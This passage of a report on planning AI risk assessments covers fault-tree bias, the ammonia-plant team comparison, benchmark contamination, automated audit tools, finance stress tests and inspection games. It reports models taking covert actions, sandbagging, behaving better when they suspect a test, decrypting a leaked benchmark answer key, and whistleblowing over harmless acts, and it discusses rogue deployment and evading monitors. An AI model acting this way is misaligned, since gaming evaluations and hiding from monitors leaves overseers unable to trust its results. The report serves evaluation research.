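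The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the missing branches as ordinary people. That seems a little harsh, because in their data the mechanics adjusted their estimates by about 41% of the amount they should have, compared with 16% for students who saw the same tree. The groups were tiny, though. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found similarly that more knowledgeable people were less biased but still didn't adjust fully. So AI specialists would probably notice more gaps in a risk report than a legislator would, but they shouldn't count on noticing them all.

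The researchers calculated the "should have" figures from the answers of people who saw the full tree, not from repair records. The figures therefore show that the two groups disagreed, but not which group was closer to the truth.

### Why it happens

The simplest explanation is that people judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of examples, and a diagram supplies examples. Hirt and Castellan objected in 1988 that the categories were ambiguous. If the diagram has no branch for the starting system, someone might reasonably file a bad starter connection under "battery". The battery's share would then be higher because people classified the fault differently, even if they hadn't forgotten it.

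*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested both ideas, along with a third, that people trust an official-looking diagram to be nearly complete. Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the story behind the tree was, and separately watched people list causes and sort them into categories. They concluded that ease of recall was a broad threat to such estimates, and that ambiguity added to the problem when a tree's designers could not remove it. Credibility explained none of the effect. This is slightly discouraging for writers of risk reports, because a warning that the list may be incomplete addresses the reader's trust but does little to help the reader think of what is missing.

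Later work suggests that the number of categories also affects the probabilities people assign. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) reports five studies in which people seemed to start by giving every listed category an equal chance and then adjusted too little. The earlier explanations could not fully account for this bias. Knowing more about the subject reduced it, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it.

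The effect on a list of AI threats could be large. With five threat models, a reader starts by giving each one 20%. If someone splits cyberattack into attacks on power systems, attacks on banks and theft of AI models, the list has seven entries, and the reader starts by giving cyberattack three-sevenths, or 43%, even though the threat hasn't changed. An assessor who divides analyst-months roughly evenly across the entries would make the same mistake.

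Tversky and Koehler's support theory (1994) describes a related effect. People judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, and a more detailed description usually makes the same event seem more likely. They tend to give a higher estimate for "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" than for "death from an accident", although the two mean the same thing. Professionals do this in their own field too. In *Auditor Probability Judgments* (2003), experienced staff of large international accounting firms judged what might be going on at an audit client. Splitting one hypothesis into four that together meant the same thing more than doubled its perceived likelihood.

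This complicates the usual argument for depth. After reading forty-five pages on eight routes to sabotage, as in Anthropic's first Risk Report, and five pages on automated research, readers may feel that sabotage is more likely, regardless of the evidence in either section. Assessors are susceptible too, because they have spent months thinking of ways the threat could happen.

An easy partial remedy is to list the threat models that nobody examined this cycle. The 93 students who saw the full tree attributed 39% of failures to three branches that people with the shortened tree mostly ignored, and the only prompt they needed was some extra boxes on the page. However, such a list could lead readers to overestimate the unexamined threats. Slovic and colleagues warn that merely discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem riskier, regardless of the evidence, and they quote an account of how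 early warnings about genetic engineering led to wild speculation. An assessor could limit this effect by stating, next to each unexamined threat, when someone last studied it and what they found.

The experiments also didn't test what matters most for a rotating design, the effect of seeing several partial lists over time, because each person saw only one tree. Someone who read about biological weapons in March might well remember them when reading about rogue deployment in June. If so, rotation would do less harm to readers' sense of the full range of risks than a permanently short list would. Nobody seems to have tested this by showing people a series of partial trees.

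### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

Assessors also have to decide which scenarios to list. If competent teams usually pick the same ones, it matters less who picks them. The best evidence on whether they do comes from ASSURANCE, a European project in which seven teams analysed the same ammonia storage site between 1998 and 2001. The teams came from consultancies, research institutes, a university and Britain's health and safety regulator.

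The site had a refrigerated tank holding 15,000 tonnes of ammonia and ten smaller pressurised tanks, supplied by ship, lorry and pipeline. All the teams received the same documents, made one visit and could ask the staff questions. They then used different methods to look for hazards. Some started with a major accident and traced its causes, some started with the failure of individual parts and traced the effects, and others went through the site section by section with a checklist.

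Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002), in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, compared the seven teams' results. The scenarios differed substantially in detail, but every team found the most important hazards. This suggests that a list of scenarios doesn't depend mainly on who wrote it.

The teams' estimates of how often each of eleven agreed scenarios would happen were much less consistent. For some scenarios, the highest estimate was around 10,000 times the lowest, partly because the teams read the question differently. For a break in one pipeline, one team counted only the ten metres above ground and another counted 1,000 metres.

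The organisers then fixed those details and asked again. Lauridsen and colleagues say that most estimates now fell within a factor of 10 to 100 of each other, but their table includes some wider gaps. The highest estimate was still about 3,000 times the lowest for the rupture of a lorry's tank, and 14,000 times the lowest for a break in the arm that unloads the lorries.

Much of the gap for the unloading arm came from one team, which had divided the accident into four causes: the arm breaking, the lorry moving by accident, a defective flange and a badly connected one. Data existed only for the first, so the team guessed the other three, and these guesses made up most of the total. Without this team's estimate, the range would have gone back to a factor of 10 to 100. The more detailed analysis therefore changed the estimate a lot without using more evidence. Support theory predicts higher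 estimates from people who spell out the causes, but the team may simply have remembered real problems that the others forgot.

The teams' estimates of the consequences varied too. For a ship's tank rupturing into the water, their estimates of how far away the gas could kill people ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. Scientists had a poor understanding of how ammonia behaves when it spills onto water, so the teams assumed that anywhere from 8% to 60% of it would evaporate.

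Lauridsen and colleagues trace little of the disagreement to the choice of scenarios. They rated the sources of uncertainty from one star to five. Differences in the initial search for hazards got two stars, and the definition of the scenario was the only factor to get five. For example, the teams interpreted "catastrophic rupture" of the big refrigerated tank in different ways. Some assumed that the whole contents escaped at once, others that the inner steel tank broke but the concrete wall around it held the liquid, and one that 40% of the roof gave way. Three teams could therefore all report that they had covered the worst case while describing very different accidents.

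AI assessors could easily do the same with "rogue deployment". One team might mean two agents running overnight on idle machines, and another thousands of agents that have taken control of the company's monitoring. For their results to be comparable, the teams would need to agree on how many agents there are, what access they have and how long they go unnoticed, as well as on the threat model.

The six teams that calculated probabilities agreed far more on the order of the scenarios than on their frequency. All six thought the rupture of the lorry tank was the least likely, and four thought a failure of the ship's unloading arm was the most likely. The seventh team counted the independent safety barriers that would have to fail, without estimating how reliable each one was. It ranked the tank rupture among the most likely accidents and the arm failure among the least likely, nearly the reverse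 of the other teams' ranking. An AI assessor who counts a company's safeguards without testing them could make a similar mistake, as Anthropic's missing biological filters suggest.

The teams also agreed that the site was not safe enough. For an accident frequency of once in 100,000 years, their estimates of the number of people affected ranged from 20 to 2,000, all above the 10 that the Dutch limit would have allowed. But the organisers had invented a very dense local population to bring out differences between the teams. With a realistic population, some estimates could have been above the limit and others below it.

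Single teams tend to be too sure of their own figures. Lauridsen and colleagues mention an earlier exercise on the reliability of engineering systems, in which each team's stated margin of error was much narrower than the spread between teams. Slovic and colleagues describe a similar case, in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the seven ranges contained it.

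This is a problem for a fixed design that keeps the same team. Because the team would carry its assumptions forward, its results might look very steady from one cycle to the next while being wrong by a factor of 100 every time. Using a second team in one cycle out of four would expose some of that error. It would cost less than using one in every cycle, and the original team could continue the series.

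### How far the plant resembles an AI company

The agreement on hazards probably won't carry over well to AI. Engineers have stored ammonia for generations and have standard checklists for it, whereas Jackson and colleagues found no accepted catalogue of attack routes for most AI threats. The seven teams also examined only ways for one toxic substance to escape. In AI terms, they chose scenarios within a single threat model, and nobody asked them to decide whether to study ammonia leaks, sabotage or fraud.

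Lauridsen and colleagues caution that although the teams agreed on which accidents mattered for people living nearby, their methods differed greatly in how well they could find specific faults and suggest fixes. AI developers usually want an assessment of their own systems to identify such faults.

ASSURANCE did not give one team three weeks and another three months, so its results don't show how much extra time helps. An earlier European exercise planned a closer test of this. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the consultancy Technica intended to analyse a similar ammonia site twice, once quickly with its software's default settings and once in detail, with much more work on the data. AI evaluators could do something similar with little extra effort. A team starting a deep study could write down in the first week what it would conclude if it had to stop there,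 and publish that alongside the final result. After a few cycles, readers could see how often the additional months changed the answer.

### What reuse does to a test

Results from a repeated test stop being comparable if its questions get into the training data. This happened with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems for models to fix. Programmers screened the problems for OpenAI in 2024, and most leading developers then reported their scores on the test.

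In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and said that it no longer measured coding ability well. Leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had checks that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark.

The first fault raises scores because models remember answers, and the second lowers them because the checker rejects correct fixes. Nobody could tell from a single percentage which effect was bigger. Reuse caused only the first fault, but years of comparing scores on the same problems had not prompted anyone to replace the faulty checks. As with ExploitGym's impossible tasks, someone needed to ask why models kept failing the same items.

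In tests of dangerous abilities, memorised answers may make a model look more dangerous than it is, which is at least a cautious error. Tests of behaviour are more likely to make a model look safer than it is, because it may recognise the test and behave better than it otherwise would.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a nonprofit evaluator, tested a training method that teaches models to read and reason about a set of rules against covert behaviour before acting. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, reports how often models took "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately underperforming on a test. The 26 evaluations covered more than 180 environments, all unlike the situations used in training. After the training, the rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%.

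But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being evaluated. When the researchers tested whether this belief affected behavior, they found that covert actions became rarer when a model thought it was in a test and more common when it did not. Some of the drop from 13% to 0.4% may therefore reflect better recognition of tests, though the study does not precisely measure how much.

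The problem had become more serious by February 2026. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo found no egregious misalignment in early testing, but the model mentioned being evaluated so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much without substantial further experiments. Apollo gave no formal assessment. An evaluator that repeated its usual tests would have had little reason to trust the good results.

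The following month, Anthropic described a more striking case from running Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a public set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. On only two of the questions, the model guessed that it was taking a test, worked out which one, found the encrypted answer key online and decrypted it. It could do this only because the test was public and had been in use for some time.

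None of these studies compared a test's first use with its tenth, so the effect of reuse alone remains unclear. Models can also recognise a new test if it looks artificial, for example if a password sits in an obvious place among files that make no sense. Writing new questions in the same style every quarter would deal with memorised answers but might not stop models from recognising the test. More realistic settings should help with both problems, and records of agents' real work help most because nobody staged them.

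### Keeping the threat model and changing the test

The problem in these findings, as with the stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, is reusing the same test rather than studying the same threat. An assessor can study rogue deployment in every cycle but build a new computing cluster each time, hide the passwords somewhere else and give the agents a different job. Even then, a company can prepare for a threat it knows will return, as banks did with their recession hedges.

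Changing the test makes results harder to compare over time. The ammonia teams' results varied greatly with small differences in how they defined an accident, so a new cluster could easily produce a different escape rate even if the model had not changed. Assessors can reduce this problem by running the old and new tests on the same model once. Suppose last quarter's model escaped in 20% of runs on the old cluster, and the same model escapes in 30% of runs on the new one. If this quarter's model escapes in 33% of runs on the new cluster, most of the apparent rise from 20% comes from the test. The adjustment is rough, since one cluster might be unusually easy for a new model, but it's far better than comparing 20% with 33% directly.

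Running tests on earlier models requires the company to keep those models available and adds work to every cycle. It would still be necessary if the threat models rotated. A test of biological knowledge that is reused after fifteen months could have leaked in that time, and the assessors may no longer have the earlier model to run it on.

### Wide and narrow automated audits

Software can now do some of this work, so broad coverage might take less effort. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that tests models in situations a person describes in short instructions. An AI auditor plays the users and simulates the tools in long conversations with the model under test, and another AI scores the transcripts for many kinds of behaviour, such as deception and going along with harmful requests. Anthropic tried Petri on 14 leading models with 111 starting instructions.

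Petri's wide search turned up behaviour that a study looking only for deception might have missed. Some models tried to report wrongdoing at a fictional company even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water in the ocean. This suggested that they were responding partly to the form of the story and not only to the harm in it.

Two months later Anthropic released Bloom, which does the reverse. The user describes one behaviour, and the tool generates many situations to measure how often and how severely it occurs. Anthropic applied Bloom to four behaviours across 16 models. It also tested whether Bloom could distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately given an odd trait, and Bloom did so for nine of ten traits. When people and AI judges scored the same transcripts, the best judge's scores had a 0.86 correlation with the human scores.

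Bloom also keeps the subject while changing the test, by writing new situations from the same description each time it runs. Anthropic built it partly because fixed tests can end up in training data. But a model might still learn to recognise the style of the situations, since the description stays the same.

Anthropic presents the tools as complementary, which seems right. A team could use Petri for broad coverage each cycle and Bloom for whatever looks worst. But nobody seems to have compared how many serious problems each tool finds on the same budget. The checks on Bloom show that it can measure a behaviour someone has already named, but they don't show that it can find one nobody has named. Petri also has the problem of incomplete lists, because people chose its 111 instructions and the behaviours it scores. A clean result on all of them could give the same false reassurance as the shortened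 fault tree.

Both tools examine how a model responds in a conversation, which is only part of what a company assessment covers. Repeated runs of Petri would not have revealed that Anthropic's biological filters were off for contractors, or that OpenAI's staff would let a suspicious test continue after an alert. Cheaper automated testing could therefore skew an assessment towards the model and away from the company. If software can test the models' behaviour across all five threat models in a few days, analysts would probably do better to spend their months on the logs, the permissions and the staff who respond to alerts.

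## What theory says about dividing effort among threat models

Automated tests may free some of the analysts' time, but someone still has to decide how to use it. Simple mathematics can show the conditions under which each design is best. It can't provide real probabilities, so the numbers in the worked examples are only illustrative.

### Why studying one threat gives only a minimum

Take each threat model, estimate the chance that it leads to a catastrophe in a given year, and multiply that by the loss if it does. When the catastrophes are rare and roughly separate, the total expected loss is close to the sum:

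total = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ

Here p is the chance of each catastrophe and L is the loss it would cause. The catastrophes must not overlap, because otherwise the same damage could be counted twice. For example, the attack on Hugging Face was both a cyberattack and a loss of control, so its damage could be counted under both.

No term in the sum can be negative, so an assessor who studies one threat model correctly has found a minimum for the total. Suppose rogue deployment has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a loss of 1,000 units. It adds 1 unit to the total, which could still be 1.2 or 40, depending on the threats nobody examined. Another month of studying rogue deployment might correct the 1 to 0.9, but the total would be almost as uncertain as before. Even the minimum holds only if the estimate isn't too high, and the seven ammonia teams showed how far apart competent estimates can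 be.

Jackson and colleagues argue that the standard for a risk model should depend on its use. A lower bound or a rough direction may be enough to choose which safeguards to improve first, but enforcing a risk limit may require cautious assumptions and an upper bound. By this reasoning, a fixed assessment of rogue deployment could justify telling a company to fix its monitors, but not telling the public that the company's models are safe.

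To get an upper bound on total risk, assessors need a ceiling for every listed threat model and some allowance for unlisted ones. Suppose rogue deployment is estimated to add 1 unit of risk, and quick studies show that each of five other threats adds at most 4. The total for the six is then between 1 and 21, and nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the five ceilings. Assessors would learn more by lowering one of those ceilings than by refining the estimate for rogue deployment. This is the best theoretical argument for at least some breadth of coverage.

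The allowance for unlisted threats remains a guess because there is no accepted standard for a sufficient set of scenarios. Jackson and colleagues' research priorities include methods for judging coverage and for telling whether an estimate is a lower bound, a central estimate or an upper bound. Until those methods exist, assessors can at least say which of the three they think they have produced.

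Analyzing one threat in more detail doesn't solve this problem, and it can make the estimate worse when there is little data. Suppose an attack has five steps, and analysts know the chance of success at each only to within a factor of two. If all the errors go the same way, the overall estimate could be wrong by as much as a factor of 32. With ten steps, it could be wrong by a factor of about 1,000. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel out, but an analyst who underestimates one step will probably underestimate others, because an AI model's abilities tend to improve together.

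Treating the steps as independent can also make an attack look less likely than it is. If five steps each have a 50% chance of success and are independent, the chance of completing the attack is 3%. If any model that can do one step can do them all, the chance is 50%.

Breaking an attack into steps is still worthwhile when there is good evidence about each step. When there isn't, Jackson and colleagues suggest building several rough models on different assumptions and comparing them. Two models might give very different estimates of annual damage but both show that better monitoring would prevent more of it than stricter passwords would, and a company could act on that shared result.

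### When the worst case covers the rest

Strict conditions must hold before a company's ability to prevent the most severe catastrophe implies that it can also prevent lesser ones. Supporters of a fixed design might rely on this implication to defend it.

Suppose assessors conclude that a company's agents could not take control of its computing cluster. One possible reason is that the agents lack a necessary ability, such as hiding their activity for weeks. That reason applies to another threat only if the threat requires at least the same level of that ability. The other possible reason is that a safeguard would stop the agents. That reason applies to another threat only if the agents would have to get past the same safeguard and it works at least as well against that threat.

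Assessing the worst case therefore covers the other threat models only if each of them needs at least the same capabilities and faces at least the same safeguards. If the assessors conclude that the worst case is unlikely rather than impossible, they also have to consider how often people or agents would attempt each harm, because a milder crime may attract many more attempts.

If all these conditions hold, a fixed assessment gives an upper bound on total expected loss. No other threat is more likely than the worst case or causes a greater loss, so the expected loss from six threat models combined is at most six times that of the worst case.

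The conditions fail whenever a milder harm is easier to cause. For example, the worst case might be an AI-assisted attack that shuts down a national power grid, which requires attackers to understand specialised control systems and stay undetected for weeks. A milder attack might lock a hospital's records through a known flaw in old software, which could take an afternoon. If the grid attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year and a loss of 100,000 units, while the hospital attack has a 1 in 10 chance and a loss of 200, their expected annual losses are 10 and 20, so the milder threat is worse on average. An assessor who tests only the worst case could correctly find that a model is no use for attacking the grid and learn nothing about the risk to the hospital. The small leak at Three Mile Island exposed a similar gap in safety planning that had focused on a break in the largest pipe.

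Different safeguards cause the same problem even when the threats are equally difficult, as with pathogen filters and the monitors on internal agents.

This suggests that an assessor who wants one test to rule out many threats should test for the easiest serious harm instead of the worst. For example, an agent that can't start one hidden copy of itself can't run a thousand of them. But the test is reassuring only while models fail it. Once they pass, it doesn't show whether they can also do the harder versions. Anthropic had this problem with its quick biological tests.

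### Twelve analyst-months and six threat models

Suppose a team has 12 analyst-months in each six-month cycle and recognises six threat models, and that the relevant AI capability doubles every four months. In the core-plus-rotation design, the team splits its time equally between the core threat and one of the other five.

| Design | Analyst-months per threat examined | Time between examinations | Doublings in between |
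|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 12 | 6 months; never for the other five | 1.5 |
| Broad | 2 | 6 months | 1.5 |
| Rotating | 12 | 36 months | 9 |
| Core-plus-rotation | 6 on the core, 6 on one other | 6 months for the core, 30 for the others | 1.5 for the core, 7.5 for the others |

Nine doublings multiply capability by 512, and one and a half multiply it by about 2.8. Under these assumptions, a three-year-old finding that a model can't do something is almost worthless. The core-plus-rotation design barely helps with the other five threats, because seven and a half doublings still multiply capability by about 181.

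Over three years, though, the broad and rotating designs give each threat model the same 12 analyst-months. The broad design divides them into six short studies, while the rotating design uses them all in one long study. The choice between the two therefore depends on how quickly findings go out of date and how much a long study achieves that a short one can't.

Suppose a finding loses half its value each time capability doubles, and each new study replaces the previous one. Between one study and the next, a finding's value averages 62% of its original level in the broad design and 16% in the rotating one. The rotating design is better only if a 12-month study is worth at least 3.9 times as much as a two-month study when both are new.

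If value rises in proportion to effort, the longer study is worth six times as much as the short one, and rotation is better. If value rises with the square root of effort, so that four times the work produces twice the value, the longer study is worth only about 2.4 times as much, and broad coverage is better. Broad coverage has a further advantage if analysts can build on their previous short study instead of starting again.

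The time it takes to get started could reverse this result. If analysts spend the first month of every study arranging access and learning the company's systems, a two-month study has one productive month and a 12-month study has 11. If getting started takes two months, the short study produces nothing. Evaluators who work inside a company permanently would spend much less time getting started, so lasting access makes broad coverage more attractive and also improves depth.

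The fixed design never examines five of the threats, so it needs a different justification. The general rule is to put the next analyst-month into the threat where it will reduce expected harm most, which may not be the threat with the greatest possible harm.

Suppose the worst case would cause a loss of 1,000 units, and the twelfth month of work on it reduces its annual chance by 0.002 percentage points. That month prevents 0.02 units of expected loss. If a milder threat would cause a loss of 100 units, and the first month of work on it reduces its annual chance by 0.1 percentage points, that month prevents 0.1 units, five times as much. A first month spent confirming that a company's filters are switched on could easily have that much effect. A fixed design is best only if the last month on the worst case still prevents more expected loss than the first month on any other threat.

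A severe enough loss can meet that condition. If the loss in the worst case were 10,000 units instead of 1,000, the twelfth month of work on it would prevent 0.2 units, more than the alternative would. People who think loss of control could end civilisation may reasonably support a fixed design if they also expect the twelfth month of work to reduce the risk, since more analysis doesn't necessarily help with a severe threat.

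Assessors can also avoid the long wait in a rotation by changing the order when important new evidence appears. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe did not agree on how often to update risk models, but generally thought that updates should follow such evidence and not only a fixed schedule. Triggers could include a much more capable model, a new kind of attack or the failure of a central assumption.

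The workshop proposed recording each assumption in a risk model, along with the evidence for it and the analysts' confidence in it. Suppose a study of biological weapons assumes that AI models can't correct a beginner's laboratory mistakes. If a test six months later shows that the newest model can, biological weapons should be studied next. Maintaining the record takes much less work than doing five extra studies.

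### How finance researchers choose scenarios

Finance researchers have developed more formal methods for choosing scenarios. In *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009) first set a limit on how implausible a scenario may be. They then search all the scenarios within that limit for the one in which a bank's portfolio loses the most.

Their measure of plausibility accounts for which events tend to happen together. A jump in unemployment is more plausible alongside falling house prices than alongside a property boom. For a simple case, suppose two independent risk factors, such as oil prices and exchange rates, can move a combined distance of two standard deviations from normal (a standard deviation is a typical-sized movement). A bank loses 3 units for each standard deviation of the first factor and 1 for each of the second. In its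 worst scenario, the first factor moves by about 1.9 standard deviations and the second by about 0.6, for a loss of 6.3. If only the first factor moved, by two standard deviations, the bank would lose 6.

Two banks with opposite exposures have opposite worst cases, and AI companies probably differ in the same way. A developer with strong monitoring but a careless outside contractor has a different worst case from one whose own agents can change its security settings. An evaluator who applies one company's worst case to the whole industry gets results that are easier to compare, but may miss the greatest dangers at other companies.

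Breuer and colleagues also compare existing ways of setting the factors that a scenario doesn't stress. They show that, of these, using each factor's expected value given the stressed factors makes the scenario most plausible. So if an AI scenario assumes a model far better at hacking than today's, it should usually assume that the model is also better at hiding from monitors.

The rest of the method is hard to copy because it needs a probability distribution for the risk factors, which nobody has for catastrophic AI failures. AI assessors could still agree on a minimum plausibility for scenarios before looking for the worst one. They could also require that a scenario help identify ways to reduce the risk, a requirement that Breuer and colleagues take from international banking guidance. A scenario in which a superhuman system defeats every possible safeguard is severe, but it doesn't help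 the company find anything to fix.

Even for a bank, one worst-case scenario may not be enough. In *Designing Market Shock Scenarios*, Abdymomunov, Duan and colleagues (2024) point out that a trading firm might lose money when interest rates rise or when they fall, depending on its position, which changes over time. They use past market movements to generate thousands of scenarios and keep those that cause the most extreme losses for some firm at some date. They then group similar scenarios and choose one from each group, which leaves a small, varied set.

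An AI team could do a rough version without the statistics. It could write 200 short scenarios, discard those that would do little damage, and group the rest by the safeguards that would have to fail. It would then study one scenario from each group, ideally the easiest for an attacker, since defences that stop that one are more likely to stop the others. Four scenarios chosen this way might test more of a company's defences than ten chosen from a list of frightening outcomes. The weakness is that the grouping depends on the team knowing which safeguards matter.

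### When to test one risk and when to test several

*Designing Stress Scenarios* (Parlatore and Philippon, 2023) treats a stress test as a way for a regulator to learn how exposed each bank is to each risk. The regulator asks the banks to estimate their losses in hypothetical scenarios, then revises its beliefs using a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining an existing estimate with new but imperfect measurements. The more reliable the banks' answers are, the more the regulator updates its beliefs.

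In this model, the most extreme scenario is not the most informative. A severe scenario makes a bank's exposure easier to see, but the bank's estimate of its losses also becomes less accurate. Suppose the regulator's uncertainty about an exposure has a variance of 1, and the error in the bank's answer has a variance of 1 + s⁴/16, where s is the severity of the scenario. The share of the uncertainty that the test removes is then:

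s² / (s² + 1 + s⁴/16)

A mild scenario with a severity of 1 removes 48% of the uncertainty, a severity of 2 removes 67%, and a severity of 4 removes 48% again. The formula is invented, but making a scenario more severe could also make it less informative in AI risk assessments. If asked what it would do if agents seized one server, a company might give a precise answer that evaluators can check. If asked what it would do if agents seized everything, it might mostly guess.

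Parlatore and Philippon find that the regulator should put more weight on risks whose exposures are correlated, because learning about one also provides information about the others. If the correlation is high enough, the regulator may focus mostly on those risks, but the best design still tends to give every risk some weight.

In the simplest case, learning one exposure perfectly removes 64% of the uncertainty about another if their correlation is 0.8, but only 4% if it is 0.2. This difference might justify treating AI capabilities and safeguards differently. Assessors could study hacking skill deeply once and use the results for several threats, but they would need to check each safeguard separately.

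The value of a test also depends on what the regulator already believes, because a test is most useful when its result could change the decision. A regulator that thinks a risk is tiny is unlikely to act whatever the result, and one that already thinks the risk is very high will act anyway. Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stricter biological safeguards without definite evidence that the model needed them. After that, another test of the model's biological knowledge was less valuable than a test of whether the safeguards worked.

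When Parlatore and Philippon fitted their model to US bank data, new information added little to decisions about general capital requirements. It was much more valuable when regulators could target particular risks. In that case, well-designed tests brought a benefit of the same order as a 10% cut in the cost of bank capital. The figures don't apply to AI, but AI safeguards are mostly targeted, so the finding favours a more varied assessment than a bank might need.

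The model has two other limits. It covers a single round of testing, so it can't compare a rotation with a fixed design. It also assumes that banks answer truthfully, partly because it would be hard to persuade so many employees to deceive a regulator. Parlatore and Philippon accept that banks can "lie by omission", since they don't have to volunteer information nobody requested. They also recognise that staff may investigate a calculation that shows a large loss but accept one that looks fine. AI developers could do either without intending to deceive, for example by not mentioning contractors' tools that an evaluator never asked about.

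### Imagining scenarios before estimating them

Assessors can choose only among scenarios that somebody has already thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes making the invention of scenarios a separate job. One group writes detailed accounts of catastrophes that have never happened. Another group, with experience in insurance, estimates how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. The organisers combine the estimates, publish them and begin another round.

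They base the idea on a US terrorism-insurance programme, which asks insurers to estimate their losses from imaginary attacks. One account describes a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m., with 100 pounds of TNT, a stated quantity of radioactive caesium and a south-westerly wind. An insurer can use these details to work out which of its customers have buildings in the path of the dust, but it could do very little with a question about "a terrorist attack in Georgia".

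Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined. Total risk is the sum of the risks from all three. Each new scenario moves one possibility from the third group to the second, where analysts can estimate it.

They also show how much an analyst who skips this work will underestimate expected losses. Suppose an imaginable catastrophe would happen once in 200 years and cost $40 billion, so its expected cost is $200 million a year. An analyst with a 25% chance of thinking of it unaided will on average count $50 million of that and miss $150 million. The total underestimate is the sum of the missed amounts across all such catastrophes. The analyst will also understate how widely losses could vary.

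This result depends on Carpenter and colleagues' choice to measure the underestimate against the estimates from their own process, which they made because nobody knows the true risk. If the insurers' errors average out to zero, the process gives the right expected loss, though with more uncertainty. But support theory suggests that such detailed accounts would raise the insurers' estimates.

Having different people invent a disaster and estimate its probability is partly meant to prevent exaggeration. Experienced insurers can give a dramatic story a very low probability, but reading it may still inflate their estimates. An assessor could test for this by giving one group of estimators the full story and another a two-line summary, then comparing their answers.

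Carpenter and colleagues recommend writing another scenario as long as its expected benefit outweighs the effort of writing and estimating it. Repeating the exercise for one kind of catastrophe may become more efficient, but the group could also lose fresh approaches. Carpenter and colleagues expect the exercise's advantage over casual thinking to be greatest in the early rounds if the casual thinkers gradually improve. A team with a fixed threat model could therefore spend a week at the start of each cycle imagining entirely different ones. This would take little effort and might show that the team had chosen the wrong core threat model.

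The model treats catastrophes as arriving at random, but real ones may not. One attack can inspire others, and damage to a power grid can spread to banks. A misaligned AI system might also behave well in the situations people have prepared for and cause harm in others. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios private for this reason, though this would make it harder for researchers to share and improve them.

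### When the company knows what assessors will check

A company can also respond to an assessor's plans. Game theorists model this with inspection games, in which one side decides what to check and the other decides where to cut corners.

Suppose a company faces two threats. Neglecting the first would cause a harm of 10, and neglecting the second would cause a harm of 5. The company has enough staff to deal properly with only one, and the assessor can check only one per cycle. A check always finds neglect, and the company then fixes it before any harm happens. To be cautious, the assessor assumes the company will neglect whichever threat leads to more expected harm.

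If the assessor always checks the first threat, the company neglects the second, and the harm is 5. Now suppose the assessor checks the first with probability p and keeps each choice secret. Neglecting the first threat causes an expected harm of 10(1 − p), because the harm happens only if the assessor checks the second. Neglecting the second causes 5p. The assessor does best by making these equal:

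10(1 − p) = 5p, so p = 2/3

The expected harm is then 3.3 whichever threat the company neglects. The assessor has reduced it by a third without doing any extra work.

| Plan | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| Always check the first threat | 5 |
| Choose either threat with equal probability | 5 |
| Check the first threat with probability 2/3 | 3.3 |
| Publish a rotation: first, first, second | 6.7 |

Choosing at random with equal odds leaves the more harmful threat too exposed. A published rotation does worse than always checking the first threat, even though it checks each threat in the same proportions as the best random plan. The company neglects whichever threat isn't due for a check, so the harm is 5 in two of every three cycles and 10 in the other.

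Keeping the order of a rotation secret helps only partly. If the assessor covers six threats in random order without repeating any, a company that has just had its biological safeguards checked knows that they won't be checked again until the other five threats have been covered. To stay unpredictable, the assessor has to draw a threat at random from all six each cycle, which sometimes means checking the same one twice in a row. This makes coverage uneven. If all six threats are equally likely to be drawn, each has about a one in three chance of going unchecked for six consecutive cycles, or three years in the earlier example.

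Surprise is also much less useful when a team's checks are shallow. If a check finds neglect only 80% of the time, the assessor should check the first threat with probability 3/4, and the expected harm rises to 4. If it finds neglect only half the time, no random plan does better than always checking the first threat.

Broad coverage, where the assessor divides the effort between both threats every cycle, could do better still. If half the usual effort is enough to find neglect more than two-thirds of the time, the expected harm falls below 3.3. A quick test of whether a filter is running might be that reliable, but a quick look for hidden misalignment probably wouldn't be.

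### When the inspection game doesn't apply

The case for the random plan depends on the assumption that the company neglects only one threat. If it neglects both, the unchecked threat always causes harm, and the assessor should always check the first. The expected harm is then 5, compared with 6.7 under the random plan. Secrecy is therefore more useful against a company that moves limited staff between threats than against one that does as little as possible on all of them.

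Companies also don't usually set out to cause harm. More realistically, a company neglects a threat when the money or time it saves exceeds the penalty for getting caught multiplied by the chance of a check. If assessors pick one of six threats at random, the penalty has to be more than six times the saving to prevent neglect. If the penalty is only a critical paragraph in a report, picking at random may not change what the company does.

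The chance of being inspected doesn't prevent honest mistakes either, but a random inspection might find them. It might have found Anthropic's missing biological filters, which seem to have been an honest mistake. For such mistakes, checking more places matters more than making inspections unpredictable.

Publishing the rotation would also do less damage when safeguards are slow to switch on and off. A company that needs a year to build a good monitoring system can't abandon it for one cycle and restore it for the next. The damage would be greater for staff time, which managers can move within days. Evaluators would still have to collect the same material for every threat before revealing their choice, much as the Fed used to take its snapshot first.

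The cautious version of the game may fit a misaligned AI system better than a company, because such a system might aim to cause the harm and could look for whatever people weren't checking. But choosing threat models at random won't help if the system can read the evaluators' plans on the company's computers.
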